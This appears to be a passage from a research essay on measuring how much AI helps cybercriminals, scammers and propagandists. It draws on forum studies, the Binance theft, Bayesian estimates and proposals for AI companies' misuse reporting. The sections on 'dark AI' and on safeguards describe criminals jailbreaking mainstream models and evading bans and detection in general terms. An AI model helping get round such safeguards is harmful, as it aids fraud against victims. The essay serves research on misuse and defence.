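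It is also easy to underestimate the skill of people who use AI. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described the search for flaws in network equipment as the work of "two Chinese undergraduates", but the group had several members, and Anthropic had identified only two of them as undergraduates. One of the two may have gained a lot from AI but was not a beginner. That student had already interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another.

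### When failure leads to heavier use

One of the heaviest users in Talos's logs had constant technical trouble. This person was building a system to email tens of millions of old addresses, under the pretence of a privacy update, and record which ones still worked. AI wrote most of the software and ran the servers, sometimes on instructions as short as "u do it".

Throughout the logged period, the emails lacked a valid digital signature, which email providers use to check who sent a message. Google's figures showed that 0.0% of them passed the check, day after day, and Gmail began to limit how many it would accept. The system's own statistics were often implausible, and its control panels kept failing. Talos found that AI spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing problems its own earlier changes had caused.

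A bad tool can therefore lead to more use than a good one. Suppose each repair has a probability *p* of causing a new fault. Getting rid of one fault then takes an average of

1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

repairs. If half of all repairs cause a new fault, the average is two. If nine out of ten do, it is ten. The operator with the worse AI would make five times as many requests to get the same result, and an AI company that measured reliance by counting requests would rank that operator higher.

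Despite these failures, Talos judged that AI had "significantly expanded" what the operator could do. The operator understood the email business well but had limited programming skills, and an unreliable system may still have been better than none. But Talos also linked the operator to a social network that, between 2009 and 2011, asked new members for their email passwords and sent invitations to their contacts. The operator had evidently run a mass-mailing scheme long before AI could write the software. A hired programmer might have built the new system too, and built it better.

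### AI in the Binance theft

A hacker can also use AI heavily without it contributing much to the crime. Talos found AI in use throughout the servers of a Turkish-speaking hacker who had up to 582 hijacked computers mining cryptocurrency at once, but nothing in the recovered conversations tied AI to the mining tools. Someone who knew only that the hacker used AI every day might have attributed the whole operation to it.

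The same question arose on a far larger scale on 29 October 2026, when hackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Other companies helped freeze about $2.85 billion of it. The FBI blamed a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied any role, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026).

Commentators soon linked the theft to AI. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) read this as blaming AI for the theft, although the quoted words were about hacking in general. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, acknowledged that there was no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack. But he thought the speed of the theft and of the transfers that followed suggested that the hackers were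 at least using AI to improve their methods.

Speed is weak evidence of AI. The thieves moved money to a new wallet every 25 seconds, which an ordinary program can do. The rest of the operation was slow. Greig recounts that the hackers first compromised an engineer's computer in June, got into another engineer's by September through a fake job interview, and reached the company's wallet tools only in late October. North Korean hackers may well use AI, but the theft would probably have looked much the same without it.

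On 20 October, the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that this was the only new element of the attack. He said every other step used classic methods and "none of it required a model".

AI can contribute to a theft even if no step requires it, so Segal's point rules out less than it seems to. Binance said it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts to break in during 2026. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 58 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 64% with 58 attempts, but 29% with 20. If AI had written the fake recruiters' messages and so allowed the same staff to make 58 attempts instead of 20, it would have more than doubled the chance of a theft. There is no public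 evidence that this happened, but if it did, an investigator who studied only the successful attack could easily miss it.

The hackers' use of Binance's AI tool also doesn't show how much harm the tool added. If they had no other way to reach those two computers, and needed them for the theft, the whole $6.34 billion loss depended on the tool. If they had a 90% chance of reaching them by other means, and everything else would have gone the same way, the tool added about $634 million to the expected loss. Binance's account doesn't cover what else the hackers could have tried.

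Whatever the right figure is, an AI company might never find this kind of harm by looking for hackers among its customers. The hackers used their victim's account, so they didn't need their own with any AI company.

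## Does low adoption show that a tool adds little?

Researchers outside the AI companies can't search the companies' records for criminals, but they can read underground forums, where people trade stolen data, hacking tools and advice. Several teams have studied what forum members say about AI, and they mostly found less use of it than the companies' reports suggest. Some observers conclude that AI has done little for cybercrime. They are using the argument from adoption in reverse, reasoning that criminals would take up a tool that greatly helped them, so if few have done so, it probably doesn't help much.

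The adoption rule partly supports this reasoning. Misusers who know about a tool and turn it down must expect to gain less from it than the money, effort and risk involved. For the hypothetical scammer, a chatbot subscription cost $35 a month in all, only about 1% of the scammer's monthly profit. Refusing it would show that the scammer expected to gain very little from it, while buying it told us almost nothing about how much the scammer expected to gain. The custom system cost $3,200 a month, so buying it is more informative than refusing it. A scammer who refuses might still expect it to bring in $3,000.

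Low adoption of chatbots is weaker evidence that they add little than their low price suggests, because scammers also consider what they believe they could lose by using one. Suppose a scammer expects a $30-a-month subscription to bring in $1,000 a month, but believes there is a 1% chance each month that the AI company will pass the conversations to the police, and that this would cost them $100,000. The expected loss is $1,000 a month, which brings the total cost to $1,030, so the scammer would not subscribe.

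Low adoption also doesn't put a limit on total harm. If 1,000 gangs each take $100,000 a year, victims lose $100 million a year. If only 25 of those gangs (2.5%) then adopt AI and it increases their takings tenfold, the annual loss rises to $122.5 million.

### What forum members did with AI up to 2025

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Their search terms included "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having AI write software from plain-language instructions). They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

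Many of these threads had little to do with AI, because the search terms included everyday words such as "model". The researchers therefore used a topic model, a program that groups similar texts, and it produced 122 topics. Eleven were about AI, and none of those had more than 100 threads in any month. These counts are too low, because the program did not assign many threads to any topic, including 43.7% of those on one site's AI boards.

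The main conclusions come from reading about 3,200 threads. The researchers picked 600 at random and used a language model to find the rest by looking for discussions of AI-assisted coding and hacking. The threads found with the model were longer and more detailed, but Hughes and colleagues found that relying on them alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, making AI coding look far more common than it was. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

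Forum members had mostly adopted AI for schemes that earn very little per attempt and already depended on automation, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance fraud. One member explained how to copy a directory of local doctors and have a chatbot turn each entry into sentences, which produces hundreds of web pages that can carry ads. Members who ran such sites complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and they used AI to publish more pages to make up for earning less on each. Their heavy use of AI was therefore partly a response to the damage AI had done to their business.

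In hacking, Hughes and colleagues saw much less change. Beginners found little use for AI coding tools because they could already buy ready-made attack scripts, or get them free once the scripts had lost some of their effect. Skilled members saved time on ordinary programming, mainly by asking a chatbot questions they would once have typed into a search engine. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware.

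Programming is also a small part of the work in cybercrime. *Crime is boring* describes an industry that leaves tedious maintenance to badly paid contractors. If a gang spends 10% of its working hours on programming and AI halves that time, the gang can do only about 5% more work in total.

### The market for "dark AI"

Criminals also advertise their own AI products, which Hughes and colleagues call "dark AI". The best known is WormGPT, a chatbot sold as a version of ChatGPT without the restrictions. In 2024, the self-described developers of one much-publicised dark AI product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They said anyone could get equal or better results with a well-known jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards.

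In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) found a similar market on 21 forums between January and July 2025. They read 163 threads, nearly half of them from XSS and Exploit, two elite forums that vet their members. People mentioned 27 criminal AI products, 21 of them only once or twice. Experienced members dismissed many of the products as scams or marketing stunts. Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminals' use of AI was still at the stage of experimental curiosity.

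The failure of dark AI products shows little about whether AI helps criminals. Members talked more about misusing ordinary products such as ChatGPT, which were better and often cheaper, so a count of WormGPT customers would have been a very poor measure of how many criminals used AI.

### AI talk and the stages of fraud

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) looked at where in the fraud process people discuss AI. They collected 373,024 posts and comments, dated February 2018 to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a forum on the dark web, which people can reach only through software that hides their location. They sorted the communities into six stages, from learning to hack to laundering the money, and searched for AI-related terms.

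| Stage | What people discuss | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and malware | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card details | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Attacks on bank accounts | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
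| Extraction | Laundering the proceeds | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The last two stages, where criminals take and keep the money, had only eight mentions between them. Those communities are small, but at the average rate for all the communities outside hacking, they would still have had about 24.

AI also came up late in these communities. The first mention in the execution stage came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the extraction stage came after 27 months. The 18-month gap could easily be chance, since three mentions falling at random over three years would all land in the second half about one time in eight. The 27-month gap is much harder to explain this way.

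A lack of talk about AI is even weaker evidence than a lack of use. Someone who asks how to move stolen money has no reason to add that ChatGPT wrote the emails to the bank. The researchers' published search terms also leave out "AI" on its own and DeepSeek, a Chinese model that was second only to ChatGPT among the mainstream products in Dupont and colleagues' threads. Sundriyal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether AI has little to offer at these stages, hasn't spread there yet, or isn't discussed by fraudsters in semi-public spaces.

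### Who stays silent

Hughes and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that successful users keep quiet. Forum members make money and gain status by selling tools and guides, so if AI were transforming hacking, somebody would be selling the method. The researchers found such trade around spam and fraud, where AI was making a difference, but not around hacking.

Low adoption is weaker evidence that a tool adds little when its users are secretive. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a tool has a 50% chance of helping criminals, and a useless tool would lead to no visible trade 90% of the time. If the users resemble hobbyists on an open forum, a helpful tool might lead to no visible trade only 30% of the time, so finding none would lower the probability that the tool helps from 50% to 25%. If the users keep to themselves, as a spy agency does, even a helpful tool might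 lead to no visible trade 85% of the time, so finding none would lower the probability only to 49%.

State hackers have nothing to gain from selling their methods on a forum. Many profit-seeking criminals also work in closed groups. Lusthaus (2025) describes organised groups that could count as cybercriminal firms, such as DarkSide and REvil, which carried out two of the most damaging ransomware attacks of 2021. Members of such groups can ask colleagues for help instead of strangers on a forum.

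Scam compounds, where AI use seems to have been almost universal, are the clearest example of what forum research can miss. Every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT daily, and 30 of the 34 mentioned instructions to reach it through a VPN. Some managers were handing out collections of prompts that had worked well, the kind of knowledge hobbyists would share on a forum. Hughes and colleagues accept that their forum data offer little direct insight into professional fraud.

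Elite forums can be misleading too. In March 2025, members of Exploit asked for a section devoted to AI, and the administrators created it. One member wrote that "AI is already an integral part of our work". But Dupont and colleagues warn that people on such forums may hold back their most valuable knowledge to keep an advantage or avoid attention from the police. Some of the people who do post are undercover analysts from security companies.

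People also stop discussing a tool once it becomes ordinary. In Dread's stolen-card communities, posts about AI got a median of eight comments, twice as many as other posts. In the hacking community, where AI came up far more often, posts about it got no more comments than other posts. Sundriyal and colleagues think this is because AI had become routine there.

People may discuss a tool less because it works or because it has disappointed them. In CrimeBB, talk about writing web articles with AI peaked early, then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues suggest this was because the methods had begun to work and people no longer needed advice. Talk about dark AI also declined from early 2024, but because the products had disappointed people, who moved on to jailbreaking mainstream models. The researchers could distinguish the two cases only by reading the threads.

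### Why useful tools can spread slowly

Even if researchers could see every criminal's use of AI, low adoption might reflect obstacles rather than a lack of benefit. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and ask what lets a new kind of crime start, grow and level off. The forum findings up to 2025 fit their six-stage model roughly as follows.

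| Stage of a criminal innovation | AI in the forum studies |
|---|---|
| Preconditions that make it possible | Cheap chatbots and image generators |
| Barriers to entry | Users need enough skill to notice the AI's mistakes |
| Pathways to a larger scale | Spam, bots and fraud that already relied on automation |
| Bottlenecks | People still have to check and edit the output |
| Weak or absent defenders | Mostly missing, since AI companies block misuse and platforms remove bots |
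| Saturation | Too many spam sites and fake profiles compete for the same people |

An innovation can stall at any of these stages. If spammers' adoption of AI stalls because the market for spam is full, they have already done most of the harm they can do with it, but if a barrier or a defender is holding them back, harm could rise quickly once that obstacle is gone.

Safeguards are one such obstacle. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week or even a few days. Some switched to models they could run on their own computers, but found them slower and much less capable. Hughes and colleagues took this as evidence that safeguards work, even though determined people can get round them, because they make misuse hard enough to keep it from growing. If a company relaxed its safeguards because it took low adoption to mean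 that criminals had little use for AI, it might be removing the cause of the low adoption.

Distrust of sellers also keeps people from buying tools that would help them. Suppose a criminal AI product costs $100 and would be worth $300 to the buyer, but four out of five sellers take the money and deliver nothing. The buyer can expect only $60 of value on average, so it makes sense to refuse. The seller of a product that works may still cheat the buyer. One member of Exploit warned that the seller of an AI system for making scam phone calls could have built in a way to collect the stolen passwords himself.

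Dupont and colleagues suggest that the police could exploit this distrust by flooding forums with bogus AI products and planting stories about criminals whom AI had exposed. If the police did this, fewer criminals might adopt AI even though the genuine tools were as useful as before.

Criminals may also be unable to afford a tool that would pay for itself. Anderson and colleagues' summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper compares cybercriminals to people running a technology start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Without investors, they have to pay for new tools out of profits. If the hypothetical scammer saved half of the $3,000 monthly profit, he would need 16 months to save the $24,000 for the custom system. The security company ReliaQuest observes that effective AI hacking tools are expensive to build and still unreliable, which helps explain why forum sellers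 mostly offer access to existing models.

Finally, the old method may be good enough. Ready-made scripts already work for many beginners, and the scam compounds held back from full automation because trafficked workers cost less than AI. Their reluctance doesn't show that AI is bad at scamming, since the AI in Gressel and colleagues' experiment persuaded more people than the human partners did. Forced labour could also become more expensive if police raid more compounds.

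### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their study to 10 July 2026, and the number of threads in their sample rose from 97,895 to 175,290. If all the additional threads date from the seven months after the first sample ended, matching threads appeared at about 11,000 a month in that period, up from 2,600 a month before. The researchers read 575 threads from the new sample.

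They found that forum members began adopting Claude for coding on a large scale in January, at about the same time as legitimate software companies. Members used it overwhelmingly for ordinary programming, such as the software that keeps an illegal business running, rather than for anything specific to hacking. Beginners complained that they couldn't get it to produce anything useful, which agrees with what Talos found in hackers' own files. Members also began to discuss AI agents, mostly for dull administrative work and running bots.

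The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* summarized the study as finding that cybercriminals were struggling to adopt AI. By mid-2026, that was no longer true for coding assistants. The more cautious conclusion, that AI hadn't transformed hacking on these forums, still held after the update.

The low adoption in 2025 and the fast rise that followed have two possible explanations. The tools may not have been worth using at first. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI to speed up their work but took 19% longer with it. If criminals had the same experience, those who ignored AI were right to, and they changed their minds when the models improved. Alternatively, the tools may have been useful for some time before criminals learned to use them.

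The timing favours the first explanation. Legitimate programmers didn't have to get round safeguards or buy from untrustworthy sellers, yet they adopted the new models at about the same time. But legitimate companies can also be slow to adopt useful tools, so slow adoption may still explain some of the delay. Either way, low adoption in 2025 was a poor guide to what criminals would do in 2026.

Forum members also didn't become noticeably richer as adoption rose. Many reported that prices for software work were falling and freelance jobs were becoming scarce. Discussions of money typically mentioned low-paid manual work as a supplement to income from fraud. Members would announce that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complain that they couldn't make money from it. Hughes and colleagues describe AI coding as a new baseline rather than a gold rush. When everyone can write software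 faster, having software to sell is worth less. So the amount that forum members used coding assistants, whether light or heavy, was not a reliable sign of whether they gained much from them.

These studies also go out of date quickly. Dupont and colleagues published in February 2026, but the threads they studied end in July 2025. The Dread study describes the last stages of fraud as "largely untouched" by AI, but its data end in January 2026, the month Hughes and colleagues saw large-scale adoption begin. Even the update by Hughes and colleagues ends two months before Anthropic reported that hackers of every kind it had investigated were letting AI run attacks largely on its own.

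## What evidence would turn use into an estimate of uplift?

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much misusers' use of AI, heavy or light, should change our beliefs about uplift. The answer depends on how much more likely that level of use would be if the tool worked than if it didn't.

Suppose, using invented figures, that we think there is a 30% chance that a certain AI tool substantially raises scammers' takings. If it does, 90% of scammers would adopt it, and if it doesn't, 60% still would, because it is cheap and fashionable. Among 1,000 such tools, 300 would help and 700 wouldn't, so a scammer offered all of them would adopt about 270 that help and 420 that don't. Seeing a scammer adopt a tool raises the probability that it helps from 30% to only 39% (270 ÷ 690).

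Sustained, expensive use, such as paying a high price month after month, is more informative. If 60% of scammers would keep paying for a helpful tool and 15% would keep paying for an unhelpful one, seeing a scammer keep paying raises the probability that the tool helps from 30% to 63%.

A quicker way to get these results is to multiply the odds by the ratio of the two percentages. The starting odds are 3 to 7. Adoption multiplies them by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, and costly persistence by 60 ÷ 15, or 4. Even near-universal use is weak evidence when scammers would adopt an unhelpful tool almost as often. If 99% of scammers would adopt a helpful tool and 95% an unhelpful one, seeing adoption raises the probability only from 30% to 31%.

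The ratios are easy to misuse. A scammer who keeps paying for a tool has already adopted it, so multiplying by both 1.5 and 4 would count the adoption twice and give 72% instead of 63%. Multiplying by 1.5 for each of ten scammers who independently decided to adopt a tool would raise the probability to 96%, but an AI company's report on misuse includes only adopters. If the company could have found ten of them whether or not the tool worked, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 30%.

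### Ranking the observations

The table ranks six observations from weakest to strongest evidence of uplift, again with invented percentages. The ranking depends mostly on how readily a misuser would do the same thing with a useless tool.

| What we see a misuser do | If the tool helps | If it doesn't | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try the tool | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 32% |
| Use it routinely | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
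| Use it at a step that limits output | 70% | 35% | 2.0 | 46% |
| Return to it after a ban | 60% | 25% | 2.4 | 51% |
| Keep paying a high price | 60% | 15% | 4.0 | 63% |
| Get better results after adopting it | 60% | 10% | 6.0 | 72% |

The fact that someone tried an AI tool is weak evidence of uplift, because people often change their minds about a tool after using it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a contest in which players solved security puzzles with an AI assistant. After using it, they expected AI to be less effective than they had before and were less willing to use it in future contests.

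How much AI helps a misuser depends on where they use it. Suppose a gang can write to 10,000 people a month, talk to 500 of them, and launder payments from 20. Doubling the number of letters wouldn't increase its takings, but doubling the number of payments it can launder might. Hughes and colleagues identify administration, customer management and cashing out as work that many criminal businesses must automate to grow. The gang would also notice a bad tool more easily at a step that limits its takings. If it could launder only 15 payments, it would lose money that month, whereas it might waste many letters without losing a victim.

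Returning after a ban is weaker evidence than paying a high price, because replacement accounts are often cheap. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, had returned and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other video-making models. The operators evidently found ChatGPT useful for making videos, but their return doesn't show that anyone watched the videos.

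Some misusers may run tests of their own. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes attackers who appear to send reworded versions of an email to see which get past filters and attract more clicks. Such tests should make misusers better at judging which wording works best. But comparing AI-written emails with each other doesn't show whether AI writes better emails than the misusers would themselves.

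Better results after adoption are the strongest evidence in the table because they show what the misuser achieved. But 72% is only the probability that the tool helps substantially. To estimate how much it helps, we need to know how well the misuser would have done without it.

### Before and after ChatGPT

The simplest approach is to assume that, without AI, earlier trends would have continued. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, did this with two websites that collect reports of abuse. They fitted the weekly number of reports to the equation

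reports = starting level + trend × weeks + jump + change in trend × weeks since release

where the jump and the change in trend apply only after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

One site lists internet addresses that people have reported for malicious activity. Luu and Samuel estimated that the weekly number of reported addresses jumped by 1.12 million, to about 24% above the 4.6 million that the earlier trend implies for that date. On the other site, which collects reports of cryptocurrency scams, they estimated that weekly reports jumped by 722 and then grew by about ten more each week. When they allowed for the price of Bitcoin and for the tendency of one week's count to resemble the last, the jump was still about 700, with a range from 58 to 1,342, but the further growth was no longer distinguishable from zero.

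The main flaw of this design is that other things change at the same time. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release, which may have affected both scams and people's readiness to report them. Two weeks after the release, police shut down dozens of websites that sold attacks. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that the shutdowns temporarily reduced one common kind of attack. So the estimates could be too low as well as too high. Luu and Samuel caution against reading them as proof that AI caused the increase.

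The number of reports may also rise without any increase in crime, because more companies have connected their security systems to the address list to report automatically. Studying a single operation, as Wack and colleagues did with a propaganda site, avoids this problem, but the operators may have changed their plans when they adopted AI.

### Early and late adopters

Researchers can rule out many of these explanations if a tool reaches some people earlier than others. They measure the change among people who have the tool and subtract the change among those still waiting for it. Events that affect both groups equally then cancel out.

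*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used this method on Change.org, a website where people write and sign petitions. In October 2023 the site gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool. Australian users got it 11 weeks later.

The researchers estimate that AI wrote over half of the petitions in the countries with access. The typical petition became 49% longer, and independent raters judged petitions written with access to the tool better written and more persuasive. But the share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to Australia. The range ran from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. There was no sign that AI helped petitioners get what they wanted, even though they used it heavily and their writing improved.

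Corpus and colleagues suggest that people who let AI write their petitions may feel less attached to them and promote them less. A propagandist could make the same mistake. However, only about 6% of the users in the data wrote more than one petition, so most of them, unlike a full-time scammer, had no chance to learn from their results.

No published study of this kind seems to cover misusers. The method's main flaw would also be worse with them, because a scammer in a country without access can buy it from a reseller. If half of the people who are supposed to be waiting for access already have the tool, the estimate will be only about half of the tool's true effect.

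Researchers could also match operations, comparing a gang that uses AI with one of the same age, size and type that doesn't. Matching would control for the differences in size that make Chainalysis's comparison hard to interpret, but researchers can't match gangs on qualities they can't see, such as ambition. There seems to be no published matched comparison of misusers either.

The petition study has the nearest equivalent, because Corpus and colleagues also compared people with themselves. Among writers who had access to AI only for their second petition, the share receiving a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, and the odds fell by 25%. AI may not be the cause, because the odds also fell by about 18% among people who wrote both petitions before the tool existed, and the difference between the two falls could easily be chance. Anyone who studied a gang before and after it adopted AI would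 likewise need to know how similar gangs did over the same period.

### When a tool disappears

Bans and outages take a tool away from people who were using it, and the resulting drop in harm roughly indicates how much the tool was adding to that harm. In the best example, which doesn't involve AI, Vu and colleagues studied "booters", websites that let unskilled customers pay to flood a victim's internet connection with traffic. In December 2022 police seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating.

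The researchers had independent records of attacks from several sources, so they could measure harm without relying on the booters' own figures. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% for about six weeks at most, and more than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day. Even a 40% fall for all six weeks would reduce a year's attacks by less than 5%. Police seized another 13 addresses in May 2023, which seemed to have minimal effect.

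The main flaw of this design is that customers can move to another booter and keep attacking. The fall in attacks therefore measures how much they depended on the seized sites, not how much booters as a whole add to harm. Banning a hacker from Claude has the same problem, since the hacker can switch to another model.

A similar case involves AI-generated sexual images of real people. MrDeepfakes, a major website for these images, closed in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other sites. To estimate what would have happened without these events, they combined other sections of each site into a mixture that had closely tracked the deepfake section before the closure.

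Activity rose instead of falling. One site's deepfake section received an average of 737 more posts a week than the mixture predicted, and a request board on another received 3,294 more. But the design can't separate the effect of the closure from that of the bill. The rise on the first site had also begun in March, around the time of a deadline under a new British law.

Removing a tool from everyone at once, without warning, would avoid some of these problems. Italy came close to this when it blocked ChatGPT in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that Italian users' output fell sharply but soon recovered because they found ways around the block.

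A technical outage gives misusers even less time to adapt, but researchers don't seem to have published a study of how one affected scammers, propagandists or hackers. Such a study would also have to cover the days after the outage, because the outage might only delay the harm. For example, a phishing gang might send 10,000 fewer emails during the outage and 10,000 extra the next day.

### Trials that give some people AI

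Researchers can avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning who gets AI. They can't give it to real criminals and measure the harm, so they recruit volunteers. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes such a trial, which the research organisation ran for Britain's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges designed to show how much access to AI helps less skilled attackers.

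The participants generally struggled even with AI, almost never solved the harder challenges, and showed no statistically significant uplift. That result soon looked out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI agents with human performance and concluded that by April 2026 AI had made hacking capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

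The speed of change creates what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call an "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Small trials can also miss large effects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on a series of biology tasks. About four people (5.2%) completed the core tasks with AI, and about five (6.6%) did so with only the internet. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group.

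Measured uplift also depends on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices were about four times as accurate with AI as without it on computer-based biology problems. Someone who relied on that result alone might expect far more uplift in a laboratory than the other trial found.

It is also hard to keep the group without AI from using it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now include AI-generated answers, and that participants may use a chatbot at home or get help from others who have one. This exposure to AI makes uplift look smaller than it is. The standard also notes that incentives can dramatically affect performance. For example, a volunteer may give up after an hour on a problem that a criminal would work on for weeks.

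Researchers can instead randomise the messages that potential victims receive, as Czybik and colleagues did in their phishing experiment. This measures the success rate directly but not the number of attempts or the damage per success, because the researchers chose how many emails to send and took nobody's money. The main flaw of all these trials is that the participants aren't misusers acting as they normally would.

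### From an effect to a total

Once a good study has estimated how much AI changes a typical misuser's results, figures on use become much more valuable. For one type of scam, a rough estimate is

extra harm = number of gangs × share using AI × harm per gang without AI × proportional increase

If there are 5,000 gangs, 20% of them use AI, each of those gangs would take $50,000 a year without it, and AI raises their takings by 10%, the extra harm is $5 million a year. These numbers are invented, and the estimate assumes the extra victims wouldn't have lost the same money to another gang.

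If the study only narrowed the effect to between a 5% fall and a 25% rise, the total change in harm would be between a $2.5 million reduction and a $12.5 million increase. Knowing exactly how many gangs use AI wouldn't settle whether AI increased harm. But once we know the effect, an error in the share of gangs using AI matters as much as an error in the effect. If the true share is 40%, the extra harm is $10 million.

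### What companies could publish

AI companies could help with both parts of this calculation. The easiest improvement would be to publish how many accounts they flagged, reviewed and banned for each kind of misuse. A report on ten scam operations covers most of the known cases if investigators confirmed 12 that year, but only a tiny share if they confirmed 4,000.

Companies could also state in advance how they will choose their case studies. Anthropic has said it looked for notable cases, but not how many it considered. If it promised to describe the ten operations with the most messages, readers would at least know that those cases overstate typical use. It could still add other cases it considered important.

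Random samples would be better still. If a company picked 200 confirmed scam operations at random and found that 30% used AI heavily, the true share among all the operations it had caught would probably be within about six percentage points of that. The company could publish the total for each category without describing any individual case.

To learn about misusers it had missed, the company would have to sample ordinary accounts too. Suppose it has 100 million accounts, checks 10,000 at random, and finds five scammers. That suggests there are about 50,000 scammers, though the plausible range is roughly 16,000 to 117,000. If the company caught 5,000 scammers in the same period, it is probably catching between 4% and 31% of them. The sample would still miss scammers whose conversations look innocent, as they did in the dating apps.

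Email companies can already count AI use in a broader set of cases. Hipolito (2025), in *Over half of spam emails now generated by AI, new study finds*, reports that Barracuda and university researchers analysed malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They found that AI now generates more than half of spam, but only 14% of business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a colleague or supplier to obtain money. The study covers the emails' text, so we would need data on replies or payments to tell whether the AI-written ones did more harm.

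The most useful step would be to link misuse records to outcomes. An AI company could give a bank the account numbers that a scammer used, and the bank could add up the payments from victims. The company could also give a social media platform a propagandist's posts, and the platform could count how many real people saw them. If the AI company banned some operations a few weeks earlier than others, researchers could compare the two groups' results during those weeks. The timing of the bans would have to be unrelated to how dangerous each operation was, and deliberately delaying bans would put more victims at risk.

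### Why companies might withhold these data

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this evidence. A scammer's conversations may contain a victim's name, savings and private messages, and checking random accounts means looking at conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Details of an open investigation could prompt suspects to destroy evidence or move their money. Detailed descriptions of how a company detects misuse could also help misusers evade detection, for example by keeping their use just below the level that triggers an alarm.

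These reasons apply more to some things a company might publish than to others. An annual total of reviewed accounts doesn't reveal anyone's conversations, and a company can explain how it chooses case studies without revealing how it found them. Publishing detection rates is riskier, because misusers might switch to whichever company has the lowest rate. Companies could reduce that risk by publishing a combined rate for the industry, or by waiting to publish until they had changed their detection methods.

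Researchers who study criminal websites have found ways to share sensitive data. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro published their data and code but withheld the names of two of their three sites, because publicity could bring those sites more visitors. They will consider giving the names to researchers after checking their identity and purpose. Vu and colleagues worked with the police before the booter seizures and recorded the sites' activity every week, so they had figures from before and after the intervention. An AI company could similarly let outside researchers start collecting data before it bans a group of accounts, provided this didn't delay the bans.
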